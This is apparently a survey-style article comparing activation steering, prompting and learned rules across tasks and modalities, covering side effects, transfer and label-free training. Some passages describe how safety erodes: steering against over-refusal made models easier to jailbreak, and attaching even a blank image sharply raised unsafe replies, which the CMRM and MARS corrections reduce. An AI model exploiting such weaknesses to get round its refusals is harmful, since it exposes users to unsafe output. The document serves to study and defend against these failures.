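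The strongest vector meant to shorten Llama's reasoning clearly oversteered the model. It cut the length by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A written instruction cut the length by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

### What steering does to the rest of the answer

AxBench tests for side effects only by measuring relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce SteerScope, an evaluation suite that applies 15 metrics to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The metrics cover the strength of the target concept and a wide range of other properties, including knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues tested each adjustable method at a range of strengths, so that no method could look good because of one lucky setting.

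Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. PSR expressed concepts more strongly, which agrees with its AxBench score, but it weakened other abilities. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Trained methods offered a better trade-off than vectors taken directly from averages or autoencoders. Some steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities. The overall figure for side effects weights 11 measures equally, so a company that cares about only some of them could rank the methods differently.

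Part of the damage comes from intervening at every token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that directly change only four tokens, all in the prompt. The vectors can still influence the whole reply because every later token can attend to those four. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems that models solved while Bao and colleagues steered them towards an unrelated concept.

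| Steering | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Concept in the prompt | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector, every token | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 68.4 | 78.2 |

The usual kind of vector almost destroyed the models' arithmetic. The four-token kind did far less harm, but prompting did less still.

On AxBench, the best four-token vector scored 1.102 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1.060 for prompting. On the smaller Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.905, compared with 1.075 for prompting. Bao and colleagues suggest that steering benefits more than prompting from a larger model, but their evidence comes from only one larger model and 100 concepts, so this may not be generally true.

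Some side effects are harder to notice. Goyal and Daumé steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On the usual checks, the models refused fewer harmless requests, kept their general abilities and still mostly refused harmful ones. But they became considerably easier to jailbreak, even when the steering method was explicitly designed to preserve proper refusals. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely more on the information in a prompt, the models also became more likely to use irrelevant or misleading information.

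The company could run into this problem with rule 4. If its assistant refused to define "lease", a vector that reduces needless refusals might fix that and pass a test on ordinary legal questions, but also make it easier for a determined user to get legal advice. A test set for any refusal vector should therefore include attempts to get around the rule.

### How much data, and in which languages

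Yang and colleagues also measured how much of its full effect each method keeps with fewer examples. On Gemma 2 9B, averaged vectors kept a relatively large share with only a few of the 144 examples per concept, as did HyperSteer, a network that generates vectors from a written description. PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples to come close to their full effect.

These shares don't measure how large the full effect is. On Gemma 2 2B, averaged vectors raised the concept score by only 0.31 points with all the data, while PSR raised it by 1.31. A developer with ten examples may get most of an averaged vector's effect, but that effect may be too small.

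Yang and colleagues tested the steered 2B model on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared the improvement in overall score with the improvement in English. Prompting kept all of its English improvement, PSR kept 92%, and averaged vectors kept 46%. The replies usually still expressed the concept. Averaged vectors, for example, raised the concept score as much as in English, but they lowered fluency by 0.58 points, compared with 0.26 in English. A company that tunes a vector on English requests should therefore check the quality of replies in its users' other languages, as well as whether they follow the rule.

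### Where activation steering has an advantage

The best argument for activation steering is that developers can set its strength with a number. In a prompt, they can write "keep it short" or "keep it very short", but they can't easily choose a point between the two. *DIAL* (2026) tested telling the model how strongly to follow an instruction on a scale from 0 to 2, and found that this didn't give fine control.

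DIAL sets its targets with the same formula as Context Steering, but with an adjustable level $\alpha$ in place of $1+\lambda$. A level of 1 is ordinary prompting, 0.5 weakens the instruction and 2 strengthens it. To avoid running the model twice for every token, DIAL trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to produce nearly the same predictions in one run by changing the activations at a single layer. For each token, the adapter uses the instruction and the most recent activations to choose a direction $u$ of length one and a threshold $\tau$, then applies

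$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau(\alpha) - u \cdot h)\,u$$

The adapter leaves an activation unchanged if it already reaches the threshold, whereas Stolfo and colleagues' method would pull it back to the target. If the activation falls short of the threshold, the adapter moves it just far enough to reach it, and may then restore some of the activation's original length.

The adapter is trained without labels, using only the text of instructions and requests. The frozen model's own predictions serve as the target, so nobody has to supply replies or a judge. For Gemma 2 9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters, and training it on 14,880 concepts took about four hours on one high-end graphics processor. The same adapter works for instructions it wasn't trained on, whereas PSR needs a new training run for each behaviour.

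On concepts that were not in the training data, raising the level from 0.5 to 2 steadily increased the concept score from 0.20 to 1.42. With the adapter, the model keeps 96–99% of its normal output speed in software designed to serve many users, compared with 41–86% for running the model twice.

Intermediate levels would be useful to the company for tone or length, but they make less sense for its four rules, because partial compliance still breaks a rule such as the ban on commas or legal advice.

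A second version of the adapter, trained on 98,625 varied instructions, was tested on IFEval. The table shows the percentage of prompts where the reply met every constraint.

| Model | Rule in the prompt | DIAL alone, level 2 | Both, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8 | 53.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 | 49.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 47.5 | 75.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.7 | 43.3 | 66.7 |
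| LFM2.5 1.2B | 83.4 | 57.1 | 85.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.4 | 40.9 | 65.1 |

The adapter alone works much worse than a written rule. Adding it to the written rule raises the scores of five of the six models by 2 to 12 points. The training data included all 25 of IFEval's constraint types, though not the same instruction texts, so the gains might be smaller for new kinds of rule.

Combining the two methods worked even better in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests. Adding one-layer PSR to the written rule raised compliance by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model. Coherence fell slightly in most cases, with the largest drop in Mistral 7B, from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. The two methods may complement each other because the written rule supplies details, such as the exact closing phrase, while the vector makes the model less likely to ignore the rule.

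Activation steering also takes up no space in the prompt. This saves few tokens for the company's four short rules. It would save many more for a 50,000-token policy, but none of these experiments turned a policy into vectors, and the results on exact wording suggest that many of its details would be lost.

A steering vector is also harder for a user to override than a rule stated in the prompt. When Bao and colleagues added text to the prompt telling the model to avoid the target concept, prompting was the easiest method to override and vectors applied to every token were the hardest. But those vectors also ruined the models' arithmetic, and weakening them to protect other abilities made them easier to override.

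## Does what is learned on one task carry over to another without labels?

What is learned on one task often carries over to another, but methods that need no labels on the second task usually need them on the first. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks. Researchers use "transfer" to describe both a method working on new problems from the same dataset and a method carrying over from maths to programming, which is a much harder test.

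Three things can carry over from one task to another: a written rule, a steering vector, or a small set of trained numbers added to an otherwise frozen model. The source task supplies the examples, and the target task is where a developer reuses the result.

### Rules written from past mistakes

Suppose the assistant in the running example refuses to define "lease", and someone at the company marks this as a mistake. A model could compare the refusal with the right answer and write a new rule, such as "if a message asks what a legal term means, explain the term". The company would then add the rule to the prompt.

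*Large Language Models Can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this idea. A model writes down rules while it answers training questions, and a program keeps the ones that come up often and usually lead to correct answers. The model then receives these rules in its prompt when it answers new questions.

Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, learn rules only from failures, for agents that use tools:

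1. The agent works through a set of training queries. The system keeps each failed attempt, together with the correct sequence of tool calls.
2. A model compares the two, finds the reasoning mistake that caused the failure, and writes an if-then rule to prevent it.
3. The system adds the rule to the prompt and runs the same query again. It discards the rule if the agent does no better.
4. A search removes redundant rules and broadens ones that are too specific.
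5. For each new query, the system puts only the most relevant rules in the prompt.

In one case, the agent had to find the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It asked the tool for the grandfather directly and got no data. The resulting rule is to look up each relationship in turn, which here means finding the mother and then her father. The rule doesn't mention Viacheslav or the particular tool, so it can apply to other families and other genealogy tools.

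Step 4 uses the minimum description length principle, which balances the length of the rules against how well they account for the data. For a rule set $H$ that corrects $k$ of $n$ failures, the cost is

$$\alpha \sum_{r \in H} \ell(r) \;-\; \left[k \log \frac{k}{n} + (n-k)\log\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\right]$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the length of rule $r$ and $\alpha$ is the penalty on length. If the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, the second part is 50.0. Deleting a rule that is the only fix for one failure raises it to 51.4, so the deletion is worthwhile only if it saves more than 1.4 in length. Deleting a rule that duplicates others always lowers the cost.

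One weakness of the formula is that its second part is the same for 20 corrected failures as for 80. If the rules corrected only 20, deleting a useful rule would lower this part from 50.0 to 48.6. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimise this part, but argue that the search never reaches that point because it starts from rules that already perform well.

Each rule also has a symbolic form with five fields: the subject area, the context, the action, the priority and the type of tool. No solver executes this form, but it gives each rule a definite length and makes rules easier to match to queries. On BFCL, one of the two benchmarks in the study, matching by symbolic form gave 56.6% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for matching by the English text. The search also affected accuracy. When a model merged the rules on its own judgement instead, accuracy was 52.1%, lower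 than the 54.8% for the unmerged rules.

### New tools and other models

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. ToolHop's queries take several steps. This part of BFCL tests whether the agent can pick the right tool from several. "New tools" means queries whose tools never appeared in the training set.

| Method | ToolHop, random queries | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL, random queries | BFCL, new tools |
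|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or rules | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Few-shot prompting | 29.9 | 37.9 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Learned rules | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.8 | 38.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning and rules | 50.0 | 45.1 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

The rules beat few-shot prompting in every comparison, though sometimes by only one or two points. Fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of labelled data, clearly beats the rules on random queries. But on ToolHop's new tools, the rules alone beat fine-tuning, perhaps because a rule like "resolve the relationships in between first" doesn't depend on any one tool. That result is tentative because the test has only 51 queries and BFCL doesn't show the same pattern.

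Rules drawn from one model's mistakes can also help other models. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.2's rules to GPT-4o, Llama 4 and o1-mini, and GPT-4o's rules to the other three models. Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o on ToolHop, where accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.4% with Llama 3.2's rules. Steering vectors can't be transferred between these models in this way, because the models' activations differ in length and organisation.

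The method used no labels from the new tools, but it derived every rule from a failure paired with a correct solution. Gao and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ based on accuracy on those failures. A small number of labels is sometimes enough. On a set of longer conversations from BFCL, 90 training queries produced four rules, and accuracy with new tools rose from 46% to 60%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a numerical score for each attempt could replace the correct solutions, but leave this to future work.

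Gao and colleagues tested each set of rules on the benchmark it came from, so their results are evidence that the rules transfer to new tools and new models, but not that they transfer to a different kind of task.

### A steering vector from another task

Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering*, tried to capture the benefit of few-shot prompting in a vector. They took 20 questions from a source task, chosen to be representative but varied, and ran each one through the model twice. One prompt, $f_i$, put similar solved examples before the question, and the other, $z_i$, contained only the question. The vector is the average difference between the activations $A$ at the last token:

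$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A(f_i) - A(z_i)\big)$$

They then added $v$ to the last token of each question from the target task, at one layer. The calculation is the same as Stolfo and colleagues', but with solved examples instead of a written rule. The answers in those examples are the labels, and they come from the source task. The developer also needs a validation set to choose the layer. If that set comes from the target task, the method uses some labels from the target task too.

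The idea came from a plot in which the step from $z_i$ to $f_i$ pointed in nearly the same direction for different tasks. The plot is weak evidence, because t-SNE, which produced it, reduces thousands of dimensions to two and doesn't reliably preserve directions. The test results are more convincing. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on five target tasks, averaged over seven source tasks. The few-shot column uses examples from the source task and shows the best result from three ways of choosing them.

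| Target task | No examples | Few-shot | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult school science | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Medical entrance exams | 53.8 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| Physics, chemistry and biology | 91.2 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Social situations | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

The vector also beat few-shot prompting in smaller tests on Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

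It is less clear what the vector carries over. On the physics, chemistry and biology questions, the source task made almost no difference. A vector from easy science questions gave 95.0%, and one from the sentiment of film reviews gave 94.4%. Since film reviews can't supply knowledge of chemistry, the vector may instead carry something general, such as a cue to give a short answer in a fixed format.

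Results from the base version of the same model fit this explanation. Without instruction tuning, it had more to gain from such a signal, and it improved more on all five tasks. On financial sentiment, its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 58.1%. The best source task for financial sentiment was spotting duplicate questions, which gave 64.4% accuracy. Film-review sentiment gave 54.6%, even though it is much closer in subject.

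The vector's lack of detail can be an advantage. In a test on Amazon reviews in six languages, putting Chinese examples before English reviews cut accuracy from 76.0% to 42% or less, while a vector made from Chinese examples raised accuracy to 87.0%. The task was the same in every language, so this shows transfer only between languages, not between tasks. The gains were uneven, and accuracy on Japanese reviews averaged only 48.1% even with steering.

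In the hardest test of transfer, a vector derived from maths problems raised accuracy on programming problems from 16.7% to 20.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 35.3% to 40.5%, while maths examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on both. These tasks are meaningfully new, but a vector that only makes the model work more carefully could produce the same gains.

### Training on a model's own votes

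In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) remove the labels from the source task too. Their method adds a separate vector of 3,584 numbers, called a bias, to the output of each of the 28 feed-forward blocks in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It still involves training, but only these 100,352 numbers are adjusted, and the original weights stay frozen.

The training signal comes from majority votes. For each problem, the model writes 32 to 64 solutions, and the most common final answer counts as correct. A solution with that answer gets a reward of +1, and any other gets −1. The system then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

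Suppose 20 of 32 solutions end in "12". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97, so those 20 solutions score about +0.77 and the other 12 solutions about −1.29. Training adjusts the biases to make the first group more likely and the second less likely, even if "12" is the wrong answer.

The method therefore depends on the right answer usually being the most common one. Vakada and colleagues prove that when the right answer is the model's most likely answer, the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with the number of solutions. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more solutions make a wrong vote more certain. On a batch of 64 problems, they found that a single answer was right 40.6% of the time and a vote among 64 answers was right 79.7% of the time, so about one in five training targets was still wrong.

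The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The untrained model's majority vote appears as a separate baseline.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained, majority vote | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Biases trained on votes | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Biases trained on correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| All weights trained on votes | 77.0 | 83.8 |
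| All weights trained on correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

The 76.7% was measured on the same 500 problems the model trained on, although it trained only on its own votes and never received the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting without training already gives 73.4%, so most of the gain comes from making a single answer nearly as reliable as a vote. This is still useful because a developer can train the model once instead of generating extra answers to vote on for every question. The maths model improved well beyond its original votes, probably because it keeps voting during training and the votes improve as the model does.

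Training the biases on votes instead of correct answers did not lower the score in this comparison. When all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights were trainable, the same change lowered the score by almost 11 points. That gap may be inflated, because a model whose weights are all trained on the correct answers to its test problems can memorise some of them.

A better test of transfer used 4,500 other problems from the larger MATH collection. With the biases left unchanged, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for the maths model, so the biases don't just store answers to the original 500 problems. But these problems were of the same kind, and Vakada and colleagues did not apply the maths biases to another subject. Cai and colleagues' vectors, built from MATH500, carried over much less reliably to competition problems.

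Training with labels on other problems worked at least as well as training without labels on the test problems. Vakada and colleagues also tested biases trained on 40,000 labelled maths problems from a different collection. Under the same test conditions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.6% on MATH-500 with these biases and 72.0% with the label-free ones, even though only the label-free ones had been trained on the MATH-500 problems. The two sets of biases fixed largely the same mistakes. Of the problems the model got wrong without training, it solved 129 whichever set it used, 26 only with the labelled set and 17 only with the label-free set.

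This overlap suggests that both sets of biases help the model use an ability it already had. Part of the effect may be on how the model presents its answers, since in the later layers the label-free biases point towards words such as "solve" and "Therefore", and towards the command that puts a box around the final answer. Vakada and colleagues don't treat this as proof of what the biases compute.

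Training without labels also makes it hard to know when to stop. Another method with the same number of trainable parameters averaged 73.9% on MATH-500 at its best point but ended at 67.0%, and its final results varied widely between runs. A developer without labels couldn't have identified the best point. The biases were more stable, but Vakada and colleagues still tried several learning rates and schedules for each task, and they needed labels if they compared these settings by accuracy.

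### What GPT-6 Astra changed in a small Qwen model

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that they asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient training. Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights directly, and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its accuracy on IFEval, the test of verifiable constraints, also roughly tripled, although the edit was meant for maths.

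The small model's main problem was that it got stuck in loops. It repeated the same few lines until it ran out of tokens, which happened in 93% of its MATH-500 answers. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes how Astra fixed this. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between their average activations gave a "loop direction" $u$. Astra then edited some of the weights in two feed-forward blocks so that each block adds an extra amount of $u$ to the residual stream $x$:

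$$x' = x + (v \cdot a)\,u$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations inside the block, and $v$ determines how much each contributes. A weight column that used to push the model one unit towards looping now pushes it five units away from it.

This is very close to the steering methods described earlier. In the post *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, ZhiW and three colleagues (2026) show that the edit is equivalent to activation steering with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the current activations. PSR is similar but learns the direction and strength by training. ZhiW and colleagues argue that Astra did what a clever researcher would do with known techniques and synthetic data. They also report that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own outputs.

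In Barry's tests, that advantage was smaller. He used a simple repetition detector on the model's own outputs to find a loop direction, and an optimisation program to choose the weights. With this direction, the model scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% when the same program used Astra's direction. On IFEval, the detector's direction scored slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.7%.

The direction needed no labels, but the full edit did, because Astra chose which weights to change, and by how much, by checking accuracy against the correct answers to training problems from two maths datasets. Barry's program fits the weights without answers, but he tuned its settings on 128 separate problems.

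### When gains reach a new task

The IFEval gain shows that an edit can help on a task that wasn't used to make it. The edit probably helped because looping ruined answers in both maths and instruction following. When Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the model's maths barely improved.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) tested this more directly with small trained edits to the same Qwen model. The edits were trained on the model's own answers to maths problems, filtered to keep the correct ones, which required labels. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the largest edit raised accuracy on GSM8K, a different set of maths problems, from 13.6% to 56.1%. On programming problems, accuracy fell from 27.4% to 23.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model finished its reasoning less often. Astra's edit scored 32.3% on the same programming problems.

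Syed also compared the edited model with the original in a mode that skips the long reasoning, where the original already scored 55.5% on GSM8K. The trained edit had mostly made the reasoning mode usable and added little ability. Astra's edit may do more when the model has room for long answers. With a 32,768-token limit, it reached 52.1% on MATH-500 in Syed's tests, and adding a half-strength version of the trained edit raised this to 62.2%.

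Another approach takes the direction from weights instead of activations. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* fine-tunes two copies of a model on narrow sets of examples, one copy towards a behaviour and the other towards its opposite, then subtracts one copy's weight changes from the other's. The resulting direction often generalises further than activation steering, for example when changing sycophancy. But the method requires two training runs and changes the model's weights, so it loses most of the convenience of steering a frozen model.

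None of these experiments tests whether a narrow rule transfers, such as whether a vector for declining legal advice would also make the assistant decline medical advice. The company could cover medical advice by changing one word in rule 4, but to do so with a vector it would need examples that separate requests for medical advice from harmless questions about medicine.

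## Do rules and steering carry over from text to images and sound?

Steering vectors computed from text alone often still work when a model's input includes an image, and a few tests suggest the same for sound. But adding an image shifts the model's activations whatever the image shows, so a text vector can affect the wrong requests unless someone corrects for the shift. Few researchers have tested a narrow rule such as "use no commas". Most have tried to improve an ability, such as counting, or to make models refuse harmful requests. The steering experiments all use fairly small open models, mostly with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger ones.

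### How images and sound reach a language model

Most multimodal models are language models with an extra input. An encoder, a separate network, turns a picture $I$ into a list of vectors $E(I)$. A projection $P$, often a small network, converts each of them to the length that the language model uses for its own tokens. If the text has token embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the language model receives

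$$\big[\,P(E(I))_1, \dots, P(E(I))_m,\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,\big]$$

The image tokens then go through the same layers as the words. Speech models usually work the same way, with an audio encoder.

Developers often start from a text model, called the backbone, and train it further on images. PaliGemma 2 3B, for example, contains the text model Gemma 2 2B. The two models' activations have the same length, so a steering vector from one can be added to the other's activations. It will have a similar effect only if the further training left the backbone's directions roughly unchanged and image tokens are represented along the same directions as words.

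In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a steering direction from text could change how a model describes an image. They showed PaliGemma 2 10B a yellow-orange image and took a "red" direction from the model's text backbone, which they added to the image tokens. As they raised the steering strength, the model's most likely answer for the colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

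Methods that act only on the output don't depend on shared directions. If a tenant sends the company's assistant a photo of the landlord's letter, a mask can still block commas in the reply, and a program can check it for "Hope this helps!". Rule 4 is harder, because the model has to recognise a request for legal advice that is partly in a picture.

### Improving vision with vectors from text

Gan and colleagues then tried to make models better at judging spatial relations and counting. They wrote 20 sentences per concept and marked an anchor word in each. In a sentence like "the cup is left of the plate", the anchor would be "left". They turned the backbone's activations on these sentences into vectors in three ways:

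- Mean shift takes the average activation at the anchor words and subtracts the average at other words in the same sentences.
- Linear probing trains a simple classifier to separate anchor words from other words, and uses the direction that best separates them.
- The third method finds the sparse autoencoder features that are most active at the anchor words, has OpenAI's o3-mini discard the irrelevant ones, and averages the rest.

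None of this requires images or answers to visual questions. Gan and colleagues then added the vector to the image tokens, the text tokens or both at one layer of the multimodal model, but never to the answer tokens.

Choosing the layer and strength did require labels. For each skill, the researchers compared 96 combinations on 500 to 600 questions with known answers from CV-Bench, a set of questions about images, and kept 150 others for testing. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions meant to improve the skill, and the researchers chose one using the same labelled questions.

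On CV-Bench, steering raised accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points for spatial relations and 3.3 for counting. These gains equal 11 and 5 more correct answers out of 150, and each is the best result from nine combinations of method and steered tokens. The chosen prompts changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +2.0 points.

The gains were larger on other datasets, where Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength from CV-Bench. The table shows the average percentage-point change for three models.

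| Dataset | Skill | Prompting | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Spatial relations | +0.2 | +6.3 |
| What'sUp-B | Spatial relations | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| BLINK | Locating objects | +0.7 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | Counting | +2.7 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting | +0.9 | +4.3 |

The largest gain on spatial relations was 15.8 percentage points, when linear probing raised PaliGemma 2 3B from 62.7% to 78.5% on What'sUp-A (a relative gain of 25%). The largest gain on counting was 34.2 percentage points, when mean shift raised the 8-billion-parameter Idefics3 from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR (a relative gain of 57%).

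Better vision probably doesn't explain all of the improvement on CLEVR. Without steering, Idefics3 scored higher on Super-CLEVR (66.5%) than on CLEVR, even though Super-CLEVR is meant to be harder. Something other than an inability to count, such as the way it answered, may have lowered its CLEVR score. On What'sUp-B, all three kinds of steering vector slightly reduced PaliGemma 2 3B's accuracy. The transfer to new datasets also needed a few labels, because Gan and colleagues used 25 or 50 questions from each dataset to decide which tokens to steer.

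These results are consistent with prompting's win on AxBench, where the prompt specified what the reply should contain. An instruction to pay attention to position adds little when a model is asked where a cup is, since the question already implies it. The experiments therefore show that text vectors can bring out a visual ability, but not that they can enforce a rule. The vectors may also be less specific than their names suggest, since one for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations.

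### Tasks defined in text and applied to images

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested more directly whether text and images share an internal form. In one of their six tasks, the model had to name an animal's young. They gave it five written examples, such as "Common Dolphin : calf", and saved the activation at the token just before an answer. Then they gave it only a picture of an animal and replaced the activation at the matching position and layer with the saved one. This method, called patching, overwrites the activation, whereas ordinary steering adds to it.

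With the written examples in the prompt, the 2024 model Idefics2 answered 13% of these questions correctly. A common failure was to describe the picture or repeat part of the input. With patching, it answered 62% correctly. The table gives the average accuracy over all six tasks, in percent.

| Model | Written examples in prompt | Image examples in prompt | Written examples, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
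| LLaVA-1.5 | 18 | not possible | 32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 18 | 31 |
| Idefics2 | 18 | 43 | 51 |

Patching also worked when the saved activation came from Idefics2's text-only backbone. Idefics2 scored 52% this way, so further training on images had left the backbone's representation of these tasks largely intact. Patching had a smaller advantage over prompting on three types of question from an existing dataset, where the written examples were detailed descriptions of pictures. Patching scored 69% on these questions, and putting the same examples in the prompt scored 63%.

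In Idefics2, a vector from one written instruction worked about as well as a vector from five examples, and it required no answers except the 30 per task that Luo and colleagues used to choose the layer. They also tested conflicting instructions. The prompt asked for one format, such as capital letters, and a second instruction asked for another, such as JSON. The model attempted the second format 49% of the time when the system prompt requested it, and 59% when the second instruction's vector was patched in. For creative tasks, such as inventing a book title, the figures were 6% and 65%. GPT-4o judged only whether the reply showed an attempt at the second task, so these figures don't measure full compliance. The system prompt was also a weak baseline, since the model rarely followed it outside the formatting test.

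### Does refusal carry over?

A model that refuses a harmful written request may answer it once an image is attached. Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured this with 1,110 harmful written questions, each paired with a harmless picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of the questions without the pictures and 61.5% with them. Even a blank image raised the rate to 56.9%, so the picture's content can't be the main cause.

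Liu and colleagues found that inputs with images occupy a separate region of activation space from text-only inputs. They think the backbone's safety training works less well there. Their correction, CMRM, moves the activations back:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ is the activation for the request with its picture, $h_t$ for the text alone, and $h_c$ for the text with a meaningless picture. Suppose $h_o = (5, 3)$, $h_t = (1, 2)$ and $h_c = (4, 2)$. The meaningless picture raised the first number from 1 to 4, so with $\alpha = 1$ the correction subtracts 3 from the first number of $h_o$, giving $(2, 3)$. The second number stays the same because only the real picture changed it.

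One version of CMRM estimates a single shift from a set of requests. This cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 5.4%. The other version calculates a separate shift for each request. This takes more computation but cut the rate to 3.2%. Accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 sometimes reduced unsafe replies further but often made the model less useful.

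CMRM needs example requests but no correct answers to them. The shift also partly transfers to other prompts. When Liu and colleagues calculated it from only the first set of questions, it still cut the unsafe rate on a separate set of jailbreak prompts from 21.5% to 6.1%. In both sets, though, the text makes the harmful request and the picture is harmless. Restoring text-only behaviour works well in that case, but it may not help when the harm is in the picture.

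In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction from written requests that the model had refused or accepted, then amplified it while the model described safe and unsafe images. The model refused more of the unsafe images, but also more of the safe ones. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it refused 96.4% of safe images. The activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed along the refusal direction.

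That overlap also shows that a direction isn't a simple measure of what the model will do. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images, even though the activations they produced pointed strongly towards refusal.

The full method, MARS, corrects for the overlap in three steps:

1. Average the activations for images of random colours, which have no meaningful content, and subtract this average from the activation for the new request.
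2. Project the result onto the refusal direction. If the projection is negative, leave the model alone.
3. If it is positive, move the activation along the refusal direction by the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted and one for refused text requests.

The size of the projection doesn't affect the size of the step, so the gate is either on or off. MARS also uses text data to choose the layer, and it doesn't require unsafe images at any stage. The table shows the percentage of images that each model refused to describe.

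| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, MARS | Safe, no steering | Safe, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Subtracting the average for coloured images greatly reduced refusals of safe images in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of them and InternVL 63.9%. With it, InternVL still refused about one in ten, which would be too many for most products.

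A model can also lose accuracy on other tasks while refusing few safe images. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of them, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to modest over-refusal, but the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers. The other four models lost almost no accuracy on MMMU.

The text direction also worked on video, though unevenly. D'Incà and colleagues tested it on unsafe videos paired with innocent-looking prompts, where it raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL.

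These experiments concern general harmfulness, which developers train models to refuse. Legal advice is a category a company defines for itself, and a text vector for it might not transfer as well.

### Explicit rules about images

A logical rule doesn't need to be adapted to images if another program first turns the picture into facts. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) uses systems built this way. Neural networks list the objects in a picture and break a question about it into steps, and a solver applies a fixed set of rules to both. One rule, in words, is "if step $T$ filters for green, pass each green object from step $T$ to step $T+1$."

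Suppose the picture contains two small green cubes and a small blue cylinder, and the question is whether there is a small green cube. The filter for small keeps all three objects, the filter for green keeps two, and the filter for cubes keeps the same two. At least one object is left, so the answer is yes.

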